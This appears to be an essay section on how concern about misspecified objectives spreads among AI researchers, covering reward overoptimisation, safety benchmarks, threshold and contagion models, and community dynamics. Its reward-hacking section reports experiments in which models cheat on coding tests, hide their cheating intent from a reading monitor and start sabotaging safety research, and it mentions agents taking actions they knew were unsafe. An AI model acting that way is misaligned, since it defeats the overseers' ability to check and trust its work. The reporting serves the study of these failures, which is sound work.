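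Researchers could use formulas like these to compare remedies. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score peaked later and higher. More training comparisons helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of collecting fresh comparisons during training. Splitting the distance into *k* equal stages, each with a new reward model, would add β*d* log *k* to the true score. In the reinforcement learning example, one new reward model halfway to a distance of 5 would raise the score there from 0.98 to 2.71. This assumes that α and β stay the same at each stage, which the team didn't test.

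Gao and colleagues tested language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the true score peaked at almost the same distance for both. This is some evidence against Russell's argument, because if stronger optimisers exploit a flawed objective more thoroughly, the larger model should overoptimise more. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they didn't think either model could deliberately manipulate the reward model. They warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

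The biggest omission is the difference between the "true" score and what people want. One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, the small reward model picked "A sponge", which the large one scored at 0.48. From 100, it picked one about a tornado, which the large one scored at −0.34. That drop is the overoptimisation the formula describes. But from 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which the large model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

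### Reward hacking after 2025

Once reward hacking appeared in coding assistants and other products, researchers no longer had to build a toy world to study it. They still needed a way to recognise it, because when code passes its tests, it may be correct or the model may have cheated. *ImpossibleBench*, which Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini published in October 2025, solves this by altering the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. No honest solution can pass such a test, so a model's pass rate is its cheating rate.

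Other researchers asked whether people can detect cheating and whether it leads to other harmful behaviour. In March 2025 OpenAI had one model read another's written reasoning, which often included explicit plans to cheat on a coding task. When OpenAI trained the second model not to write such plans, it still cheated but often hid its intention. That November, Anthropic reported an experiment in which it told a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to sabotage safety research, which nobody had trained it to do. When Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but mostly didn't develop the tendency to sabotage.

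These experiments show what can happen, but not how often it happens in normal use. Anthropic chose tasks it knew were vulnerable, and an impossible test puts more pressure on a model to cheat than most users would.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools). In several, agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. A few gave preliminary evidence that more capable models misbehave more on their own initiative, which fits Russell's argument better than Gao's result did. But 34 of the 40 ran the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that imitates the real one.

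### Two ways to present the same agenda

A research agenda must also attract people who don't yet share the concern behind it. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for the general machine learning community. They described four areas: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying hazards), alignment, and "external safety", which includes using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks. Hendrycks later presented much of the same agenda on the Effective Altruism Forum as a way to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential.

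| Problem | Typical reason in *Unsolved Problems* | Reason in terms of existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Attackers can alter malicious software so that a detector misses it | An AI system may exploit flaws in another system that represents human values |
| Anomaly detection | Operators of dangerous systems need early warning of hazards | People need to catch rogue or deceptive AI systems before they do more damage |
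| Honesty | Models invent fluent explanations, so people can't monitor them properly | A model could hide its plans until people can no longer stop it |

Hendrycks explained the milder version in the Alignment Newsletter. He and his co-authors left out the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to avoid alienating readers, and mostly left existential risk implicit. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and thought that research exclusively about AGI could never grow that large. He hoped to win people over with interesting problems and prestige rather than philosophical arguments. He also thought that researchers who wouldn't address familiar risks would be even less likely to address unprecedented ones.

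The milder framing lets a researcher who doubts that AI could destroy humanity work on anomaly detection for good reasons of her own. It fits Kuhn's account, in which a puzzle doesn't need an important purpose to attract people. Field's reading test offers some indirect support for this framing, because texts about catastrophic AI risk changed experts' beliefs no more clearly than an ordinary magazine article did.

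But a researcher's reason for studying a problem influences which form of it they choose. Someone who wants a warning system for a factory can reasonably test whether it notices unusual sensor readings, while someone worried about a deceptive AI system has to assume that the system is trying to look normal. Hendrycks pointed out in the later version that researchers had paid less attention to anomalies designed by an adversary. If people learn only the milder reason, they may solve the easier form of the problem and think no more work is needed.

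Trust can also suffer, because a researcher who joins to work on reliable software may feel misled if she later discovers that her recruiters were mainly thinking about human extinction. Hendrycks reduced this risk by explaining his choice in public, although in places most of the intended readers would probably never see.

Nobody has tested which framing leads more people to change their work. Safety's share of conference papers has grown since 2021 but is still far below the one-third share Hendrycks wanted. There is little sign that a shared vocabulary of present and future hazards brought safety and ethics researchers together. Roytburg and Miller found that, in 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 2020 to 2025, 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. Their division is rough, though, because they classified papers by keywords, and 51 per cent of researchers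 with at least two papers had used keywords from both.

### When the simplified problem takes over

Adversarial robustness is an example of a problem that became very easy to measure. Researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, could make a neural network misclassify it. They soon stated the problem precisely: given a picture *x* that the network classifies correctly, find a change δ, no larger than a limit ε, such that the network misclassifies *x* + δ. Under one common limit, the attacker can change the brightness of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. A defence succeeds if the network's accuracy stays high under attack.

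This was an excellent puzzle, and it attracted a great deal of work. In his post on existential risk, Hendrycks noted that one paper on the puzzle had over 10,000 citations, while the most cited paper on anomaly detection had little more than 1,000.

The dispute is over the limit ε, which makes the problem precise but doesn't describe most real attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that malicious software doesn't need to look almost identical to a harmless program, as long as the detector misses it. Someone trying to get a film past a copyright filter can rotate the picture. A defence that works only against tiny changes would stop neither attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that simplified problems help drive progress but advise researchers not to focus too heavily on any one of them.

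Defenders of this research reasonably respond that attacks on images give an early view of what a strong optimiser can do, because an attacker can calculate exactly which change would do the most damage. This is relevant to misspecified objectives because training a language model to maximise a reward model's score is also a search for inputs that the reward model misjudges. Some of the techniques also carried over to language models. Ren and colleagues describe a close counterpart of the standard image attack, in which an attacker adds a string of text to a request so that a chatbot gives a harmful answer.

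The early work therefore wasn't wasted, but for it to stay relevant, somebody had to check from time to time whether the attacker in the puzzle still resembled a real one. Researchers could publish for years without checking, because solving the puzzle didn't require it.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A benchmark can also fail by measuring something researchers were already improving for other reasons. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting research as safety work when it improves safety no more than it improves other properties of AI systems. They tested how easily common safety benchmarks allow this.

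They first collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They put the tests on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most. This combination gave each model a single capabilities score, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results.

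Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. This is 100 per cent if the order is the same and −100 per cent if it is reversed. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, the correlation is 90 per cent. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 per cent as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

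| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (used in work on scalable oversight) | The model understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Its answers are of the kind that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer its answers | 62.1% |
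| GCG jailbreaks | It resists computer-generated attacks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves well in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with models' capabilities. A company could therefore train a larger model, report better results on TruthfulQA and ETHICS, and call that progress on safety.

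The choice of formula alone can determine how closely a measure of calibration tracks accuracy. A well-calibrated model is, for example, right 70 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 per cent. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, for which lower is better. A model that is always 60 per cent confident and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that is always completely confident and is right 90 per cent of the time is overconfident, but it gets a better score of 0.10 because accuracy also lowers the score. In the tests on language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone.

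#### What this means for misspecified objectives

Ren and colleagues list Russell's passage about the *n* variables among the "dubious intuitive arguments" for working on alignment. They show that the usual alignment benchmarks mostly track capabilities, and conclude that such arguments are a poor guide to research.

Their results support a narrower conclusion. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure whether people like a model's answers, as InstructGPT's researchers did, and more capable models naturally give better answers. Neither would detect a system that satisfies its judges but does badly by the standard that matters. The sycophancy test comes closer to Russell's concern, because telling users what they want to hear can win their approval without helping them. More capable models did worse on that test, as he would have predicted.

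The finding makes papers on alignment training and scalable oversight a weaker proxy for work on misspecified objectives. If many of those papers rely on benchmarks like MT-Bench and QuALITY, much of the progress they report may be in capability.

#### Replies to the study

In the discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the paper, one reader objected that the correlations reflect the history of AI rather than the benchmarks. More capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if the benchmark measured safety perfectly. A co-author of the paper agreed that the result depends on the choice of models and called it a practical starting point. The study's results for base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots, partly answer the objection. Their correlation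 was 69.7 per cent on TruthfulQA and 64.2 per cent on MT-Bench. These figures are lower than for chat models but still high, so later safety training can explain only part of the effect.

Another reader pointed out that a high correlation matters little if all the models get nearly the same score, since nobody can then advertise a big improvement. The author largely accepted this too.

The small number of models is another weakness. By a rough calculation, with 26 models a measured correlation of 40 per cent is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 70 per cent. For a measured correlation of 80 per cent, the range is narrower, at about 60 to 90. The study is therefore stronger evidence that some benchmarks track capabilities closely than that others do not.

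A negative correlation with capabilities doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is good either. The WMDP test asks about dangerous knowledge and reverses the score, so it still measures capability. It is useful for researchers trying to remove that knowledge from a model, but it doesn't measure what the model would do with it.

The replies don't settle what a researcher should do about a benchmark whose scores rise with general capabilities. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve by themselves, which makes sense if the benchmark measures the danger well. If it doesn't, the danger may remain even when models score very well, and the better response is to build another benchmark.

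#### Later tests

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, to see whether benchmarks on the same subject rank models in the same order. Capability benchmarks usually did, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content, some pairs of benchmarks had correlations that were near zero or negative. This may mean that some of the benchmarks are bad, or that a word like "bias" covers several different things.

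Benchmarks were also more likely to agree when they used the same kind of scoring than when they covered the same subject. If a company reports a single safety score, its ranking could therefore depend more on whether the test uses multiple choice or an AI judge than on the kind of safety the company claims to measure.

Desai and colleagues also confirmed that some safety tests measure capability. In BBQ, a benchmark for bias, a model might be told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may one that reasons badly. The models' accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to their results on reasoning benchmarks than to their results on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a new model.

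*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four safety benchmarks for agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each as safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels everything "unsafe" catches all of them, and 52.7 per cent of its warnings are correct. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69, higher than that of five of the 21 real models.

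How closely R-Judge tracked capability depended on the scoring method. F1 scores correlated at 0.76 with a standard knowledge test, but the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe correlated at only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 across the first nine models tested. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and another benchmark, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, also disappeared once 18 models had been tested. Conclusions for or against a safety benchmark deserve little confidence when they rest on only a handful of models.

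Many of these problems are easy to find before a benchmark becomes popular. Desai and colleagues released their data so that the designer of a new test can run it on some of the same models and see which existing benchmarks it resembles. She can also score a program that gives the same answer every time, as Wang and colleagues did. For a test of reward hacking, she could include a model that refuses every task. That model would never cheat, and if it ranked first, the test would need a second measure of whether a model completes the tasks.

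## Spreading the concern from a few researchers to many

Once reward hacking has a benchmark, a researcher can start work on it, but she will usually hear about it from somebody else first. Hearing about it takes no effort, and one popular post can reach most of a field in a day. Changing her research takes months of work, so she will probably look at what her colleagues are doing before she tries it. In Undark's *Five Questions for Damon Centola*, the sociologist says that weak ties, such as those between acquaintances, spread information well, but that for a complex behaviour to spread "we need more than awareness".

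### How one missing person can stop the spread

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled decisions whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people have already made them. Each person in the model has a threshold, which is the share of the group they must see act before they join in.

His example is a crowd of 100 people in a square who might riot. One has a threshold of 0 and will break a window alone. The next has a threshold of 1, the next 2, and so on up to 99. The first person's broken window brings in the second, the two of them bring in the third, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined. If somebody with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody else joins.

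If *F*(*x*) is the share of the group whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) is the share acting at time *t*, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]. The spread stops at the first share for which *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the first crowd *F*(1%) is 2 per cent, so a second person joins, but in the altered crowd it is 1 per cent, so no one else does.

The same could happen in two fields of 100 researchers deciding whether to take up safety work. A survey would find almost identical opinions in both, yet one field would end up with 100 safety researchers and the other with only one. Granovetter thought his model was particularly useful where most people favour an action that the group doesn't take, and he warned against inferring what individuals want from what the group does.

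Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give a more extreme case. If 100 people would each join only after one other person had, nobody joins, because nobody will go first. This happens even though nearly all of them are more willing to join than their counterparts in Granovetter's first crowd.

Macy and Evtushenko also found that Granovetter's example exaggerates how much depends on one person, because real people don't apply their thresholds exactly. They replaced the strict rule with a probability of joining, *p* = 1/(1 + exp[*m*(*T* − *L*)]), where *T* is the person's threshold, *L* is the percentage of the group already acting, and *m* is how strictly people keep to their thresholds. At *m* = 0.2, one of the values they used, someone in a group of 100 with a threshold of 2 who sees one other person acting has a 45 per cent chance of joining, so the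 missing person hardly matters. A wide gap between thresholds is harder to cross, since someone with a threshold of 30 who sees two people acting has only about a 0.4 per cent chance of joining.

This suggests finding the researchers who would switch to a safety concern if one or two colleagues did, and helping them start. Making the whole field slightly more worried might achieve less. These researchers are hard to identify, but a survey could ask respondents how many people in their department would have to work on misspecified objectives before they considered it themselves. That would be more informative here than another question about how important the problem is.

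### Why one contact is often not enough

Everyone in Granovetter's square can see everyone else, whereas researchers mainly see their own colleagues and co-authors. Granovetter had argued in earlier work that things spread further through weak ties, because acquaintances connect otherwise unconnected groups. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) accepted this for news and diseases, which one contact can pass on. But when a behaviour requires sacrifice or is risky or controversial, people may want to see it from several sources before they adopt it. Centola and Macy call this a complex contagion.

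In a complex contagion, whether someone adopts a concern depends on how many different people they hear it from, rather than how many times they hear it. If each conversation simply had a 10 per cent chance of persuading someone, seven conversations would have a 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 per cent, chance, even if they were all with the same enthusiastic colleague. In a complex contagion, that colleague would still count as one source.

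Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might need several sources before adopting a behaviour, and each has a plausible counterpart in research. Some behaviours are worthwhile only when others join in. A benchmark, for example, is of little use until several groups report results on it. A surprising claim is more credible when it comes from several people, and doctors were reluctant to adopt medical innovations until they saw colleagues using them. An odd choice seems more legitimate once a few friends have made it, so a student has less explaining to do if two others in her laboratory already study reward hacking. Finally, emotions build up when people gather, and workshops may partly serve this purpose.

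Suppose roboticists take up safety work only after two of their contacts have. A roboticist who knows just one safety researcher, at another university, hears the news but doesn't switch, so the spread stops with her. If two safety researchers each work with the same two roboticists, both roboticists switch, and then so does a third who knows them both. Centola and Macy call such overlapping connections a wide bridge. According to *Complex contagions* (2022), a later review, strong ties form wide bridges naturally because they cluster together, although wide bridges can also span long distances. On this theory, sending three safety researchers to visit one robotics group should work better than sending one to each of three groups.

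*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) challenges this advice. When the model allows for noise in people's decisions, creating long ties spreads behaviour faster than introducing people who already share a friend. This is probably because a single early adopter at the far end of a long tie can start a new cluster.

Which advice is better depends on how often researchers act on a single contact. They probably do so quite often when the action takes little effort, such as adding a ready-made safety test to an experiment, so one conference talk may be enough. When researchers choose a thesis topic, several close colleagues are likely to matter more than a single talk.

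### How large a minority has to be

A determined minority can sometimes change what everyone else does. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how large that minority must be. The researchers recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members were paired at random, shown a picture of a face, and asked to type a name for it. Partners earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each player saw only their own and their partner's choices.

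Each group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then introduced confederates who always pushed a different name. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25 per cent of members, and on average only 6 per cent of the others were using the new name by the last round. In the other five, confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and most of the others in each group adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, one extra confederate was enough to make the new name catch on.

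Centola and colleagues explain the jump with a model in which people choose the name most likely to match, judging by their recent partners. The participants behaved as though they remembered roughly the last 9 to 13 rounds. If 15 per cent of the people someone meets use the new name, the chance that more than half of her last 12 partners used it is about 0.07 per cent. If 25 per cent use it, the chance is about 1.4 per cent, or 20 times as high. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for the rest.

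Centola and colleagues point out that the 25 per cent figure is not a law. It varies with people's memory, among other things, and it comes from ten small groups. They explain in the supplementary materials that anyone in a group could meet anyone else. Research fields are much more clustered, so safety researchers could be 5 per cent of a field but 40 per cent of one laboratory.

The payments are a bigger obstacle to applying the result. Participants lost money whenever they used a different name from their partner, whereas a researcher can study reward hacking successfully even if nobody near her does. The experiment is a better model of conventions, such as what reviewers expect a paper to contain. Suppose a quarter of reviewers insist that any paper on a new AI agent report how often the agent cheats. If each paper has four reviewers, the chance that at least one insists is 1 − 0.75⁴,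 or 68 per cent. Most authors would then be wise to measure this, including those who think it pointless.

### Prestige and gatekeepers

Ideas in science also spread when people change jobs. In *Prestige Drives Epistemic Inequality in the Diffusion of Scientific Ideas* (2018), Allison Morgan and colleagues studied 5,032 faculty members at all 205 doctorate-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada, and the titles of about 200,000 of their publications. They followed five research topics and found that hiring helps spread them, because new professors bring their topics with them.

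Morgan and colleagues then simulated how ideas would spread through this hiring network. An idea from a prestigious department spread faster and further than an equally good one from a less prestigious department. Prestigious departments train many of the professors whom other departments hire, so their ideas have more ways to reach those departments.

For safety research, this suggests that ten doctoral students at a leading department could eventually spread the concern further than ten at a department whose graduates rarely become professors. But the simulations treated ideas like diseases, so one new hire could be enough to spread an idea through a department. If professors take up safety only after several colleagues have, a lone hire may have little effect, wherever she trained. The result also gives outsiders a reason to be cautious when judging the concern, since prestige can spread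 weak ideas as well as good ones.

Leading scientists can also keep a field from changing. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), studied the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in those specialities, while other researchers published about 8 per cent more. The other researchers' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the dead scientists had controlled journals or grants, so deliberate obstruction can't be the main explanation. Newcomers seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still active.

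If AI research works the same way, a famous researcher who calls safety concerns silly may discourage students without rejecting any of their papers, and could remove that obstacle by changing her mind. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, began to warn publicly about AI in 2023, which may have made the subject safer for younger researchers to work on. This is an extrapolation from biology, though. The same reasoning also applies to safety research, where a few dominant researchers could discourage newcomers with different ideas about what the danger is.

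### Attempts to persuade AI researchers

In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML. Gates asked what they expected from AI, presented arguments about misaligned systems, and discussed their objections. When Gates contacted them again five or six months later, 51 per cent of those who replied said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Only 15 per cent said it had led them to do anything new at work.

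Both figures may be too high, because people were reporting to the person who had tried to interest them in the subject, and something as small as reading a paper could count as a new action. There was also no comparison group. Still, few other attempts at persuasion in AI have included a question about work, and in this one more than three times as many people reported an effect on their beliefs as on their work.

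Gates and the computer scientist Collin Burns later tested which safety texts appeal to machine learning researchers. They asked 28 researchers how much they liked each text, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The researchers preferred technical pieces by other machine learning researchers to more philosophical ones. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, ranked first, and a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power ranked last. Russell's 2014 comment ranked in the middle, although it was the most convincing of the four texts in Field's reading test, which compared it with different texts.

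One would expect this if credibility depends partly on who is speaking, but the test can't separate the author's effect from that of the style or the argument. A high rating also doesn't show that a text changes what its readers do.

#### An evening at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) measured the effect of a live event on its audience. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, after which Soares took questions from the audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions anonymously before and after the event.

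In one question, respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies carry on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 respondents didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which makes the change look larger than it was, because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one.

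| Familiarity with the subject before the event | People | Gave a higher risk afterwards | Gave a lower risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers moved the most. None of the ten self-described experts moved up and two (20 per cent) moved down, though ten people is a small sample. The event may have persuaded people mainly by telling them things they hadn't heard, which would do less for researchers who already know the arguments.

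The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title. This can't have produced the rise by itself, since Kestin and Soares compared each person's answers before and after the talk, but it limits whom the result applies to. Attendees gave a median risk of 50 per cent before the talk, compared with 5 per cent among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. A talk that moves an interested person from 50 to 70 per cent might do nothing for a sceptic at 5 per cent, who probably wouldn't attend. Only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers, in any subject. Before the talk, 93 per cent agreed that AI risk should be a global priority, which left little room for change.

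Another problem is that 40 people answered only the first survey. Among the 89, 29 moved up and 6 moved down, so the net upward shift would disappear if 23 of the 40 had also moved down. That is unlikely, but people who disliked the talk may well have been quicker to leave. Some who stayed may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares asked only about beliefs, immediately after the event, so their results can't show whether any change in opinion lasted or led to action.

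### The community that carried the concern

For years, a small, close-knit community kept the concern alive. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, an ethnographic study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how its members recruit one another and decide what counts as knowledge. It describes how overlapping groups interested in effective altruism and existential risk merged into one community through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) draws on this work to describe a community that developed mainly outside universities, with its own terminology and overlapping sources of funding.

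Centola and Macy's theory helps explain why this worked. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics considered AI safety "very fringe". People who take up a fringe subject need support from several sources. A dense community provides that support, but its density also leaves few wide bridges to everybody else.

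Transformer's article criticising the community describes researchers who live, work and socialise together in a few places, mainly London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and who often depend on the same funders. (The largest of these, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.) They often publish on the forum LessWrong, where posts get quick and detailed replies but no formal review. Krueger has collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for avoiding the usual conferences, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me," not knowing how to write a machine learning paper, and being too busy.

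The critics think this makes the research worse as well as harder to spread. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. One group of researchers has compared studies of scheming by AI systems to the ape language research of fifty years ago, in which hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none mentioned an independent replication or outside audit of its central claim. This evidence is very thin, since one person judged all ten papers and the true share of papers that mention one could be as high as 28 per cent. Nine of the ten did discuss the limits of their results.

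Defenders reply that conference peer review is slow and often bad. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Reviewers are overworked, and some use a chatbot to do their reviews. People who already know and trust one another can also share information faster.

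These are good reasons to publish quickly, but a researcher who has posted a result on a forum can still submit it to a conference later. If the aim is to get other machine learning researchers to work on the problem, publishing where they will read it may achieve more, even if it takes longer.

The criticism also fits the whole field less well than it once did, because most of the recent growth in safety papers comes from outside this community. Some of those papers, though, may be older work relabeled as safety research.

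#### Safety and ethics

Ethics researchers also worry about what AI does to people, but safety researchers may not reach them easily, because the two groups mostly collaborate separately. In Roytburg and Miller's network study, 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, compared with about 50 per cent if people chose co-authors without regard to field. Researchers from different fields were also harder to connect through chains of co-authors. Chains of up to five steps linked 16.9 per cent of these pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

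Part of the 83 per cent comes from classifying authors by their papers. Someone who writes only safety papers cannot share a paper with someone who writes only ethics papers, because the joint paper would change at least one of their labels. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this. The two communities are probably separate, but less so than the figure suggests.

Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the two sides. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the sides. The figure was still 53 per cent when the labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration reflects how AI researchers collaborate in general. The concentration nonetheless means that many of the connections could be lost if a few people left, and that most of them are narrow bridges, which spread news more easily than new habits.

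Safety and ethics researchers' different ideas of harm may be a deeper obstacle. Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that 11 per cent of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. Only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race. Their definitions put most work on social bias under ethics, which explains some of the difference. But an ethics researcher who reads those abstracts may reasonably conclude that safety research isn't about the people she is trying to protect.

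Neither study measures how closely safety researchers are connected to the rest of machine learning, which matters more for whether the concern becomes a priority in the larger field. Researchers could measure this with the same methods by counting how many people who publish on safety also write papers with people who never have.

### Public statements as signals

A public statement can reach people outside the community's own networks. It shows them who else is concerned, which helps if people have kept quiet because they wrongly believe few others share their view (pluralistic ignorance). AI researchers do misjudge one another's views. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Julian Michael and colleagues asked natural language processing (NLP) researchers for their own opinions and their guesses about the rest of the field's. Respondents guessed that nearly half the field believed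 scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only about 17 per cent did.

The best-known example is the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It is 22 words long and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because it leaves out how AI might kill everyone and what to do about it, people who disagreed about both could sign.

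The statement made it clear to everyone at once that concern was respectable. After that, a student whose supervisor called the subject science fiction could point to two Turing Award winners among the signatories. But a signature shows little more than what someone says they believe, so a researcher who is waiting for colleagues to work on the problem learns much less from the list than one who is waiting for them to say they are worried.

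There is little evidence that the statement changed opinion in the field. In the AI Impacts surveys, support for more safety research hardly changed between 2022 and late 2023. Kestin and Soares cite two polls that used the statement's wording. In July 2023, 70 per cent of US voters agreed with it, and in 2024 about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did. Neither poll has an earlier round for comparison. The most likely effect is that the statement may have changed what researchers thought their colleagues believed, but AI Impacts didn't ask about that.

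The evidence about what researchers work on is stronger but harder to interpret. Silva and Oduro covered more conferences than the earlier count did and also found the sharpest rise between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5 to 4.0 per cent of accepted papers. This timing is consistent with the statement having had an effect, because researchers submitted most of the 2023 papers before it and the 2024 papers after it. But by then capable language models had also become easy to obtain and study.

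The topics of the new papers suggest that the new models did more than the statement about extinction to draw people in. In Silva and Oduro's count for 2020 to 2025, 72 per cent of safety papers were about interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training. Good language models give researchers plenty to do in these areas whether or not they fear extinction. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent, were about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. One might expect more papers on such dangers if the statement had drawn people in. It may still have had an effect, since some researchers may have chosen interpretability because of it.

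In July 2026, employees of frontier labs published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, with more than 1,100 signatures at launch. It is probably a stronger signal to their colleagues than the 2023 statement. An engineer at one of these labs may never have met Hinton, but she works with people who signed this letter and who had their own careers at the company to consider when they did.

The strength of the signal depends on which teams the signatories work in. If the labs had 15,000 employees between them, 1,100 signatories would be about 7 per cent, far below the share that tipped the groups in Centola's experiment. But in a team of ten where four people have signed, the other six see that 40 per cent of their team has signed. Threshold models suggest that the letter would have the most effect in such teams and hardly any in teams where nobody signed.

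It is too soon to tell whether the letter changed anyone's work. The latest AI Impacts survey dates from December 2024, and researchers submitted their ICLR and ICML 2026 papers months before the letter appeared. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face in the same month as the letter, which could have changed opinions and projects even without it. A lab could test for an effect by comparing teams that had similar concerns and work beforehand but different numbers of signatories, and counting how many non-signatories had moved to safety work a year later.

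## Funding, jobs and credit for safety work

A doctoral student may be convinced that misspecified objectives matter and know several people who study them, but she still has to finish her thesis and find a job. Whether she changes topic depends partly on how that would affect her publications, income and prospects. A professor who shares her opinion would risk much more by changing topic.

### What a researcher gains and loses by switching

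A researcher can compare two topics by adding up what each would bring over the next few years in credit (papers, citations and reputation), salary or grants, computing power and job prospects. The comparison also has to include the drawbacks of switching, such as the time needed to learn the new subject and any code, data and contacts that would become less useful.

The table gives invented values for two researchers over five years, in thousands of dollars. It counts each paper as worth $10,000 to its author, which is artificial but makes the rows comparable.

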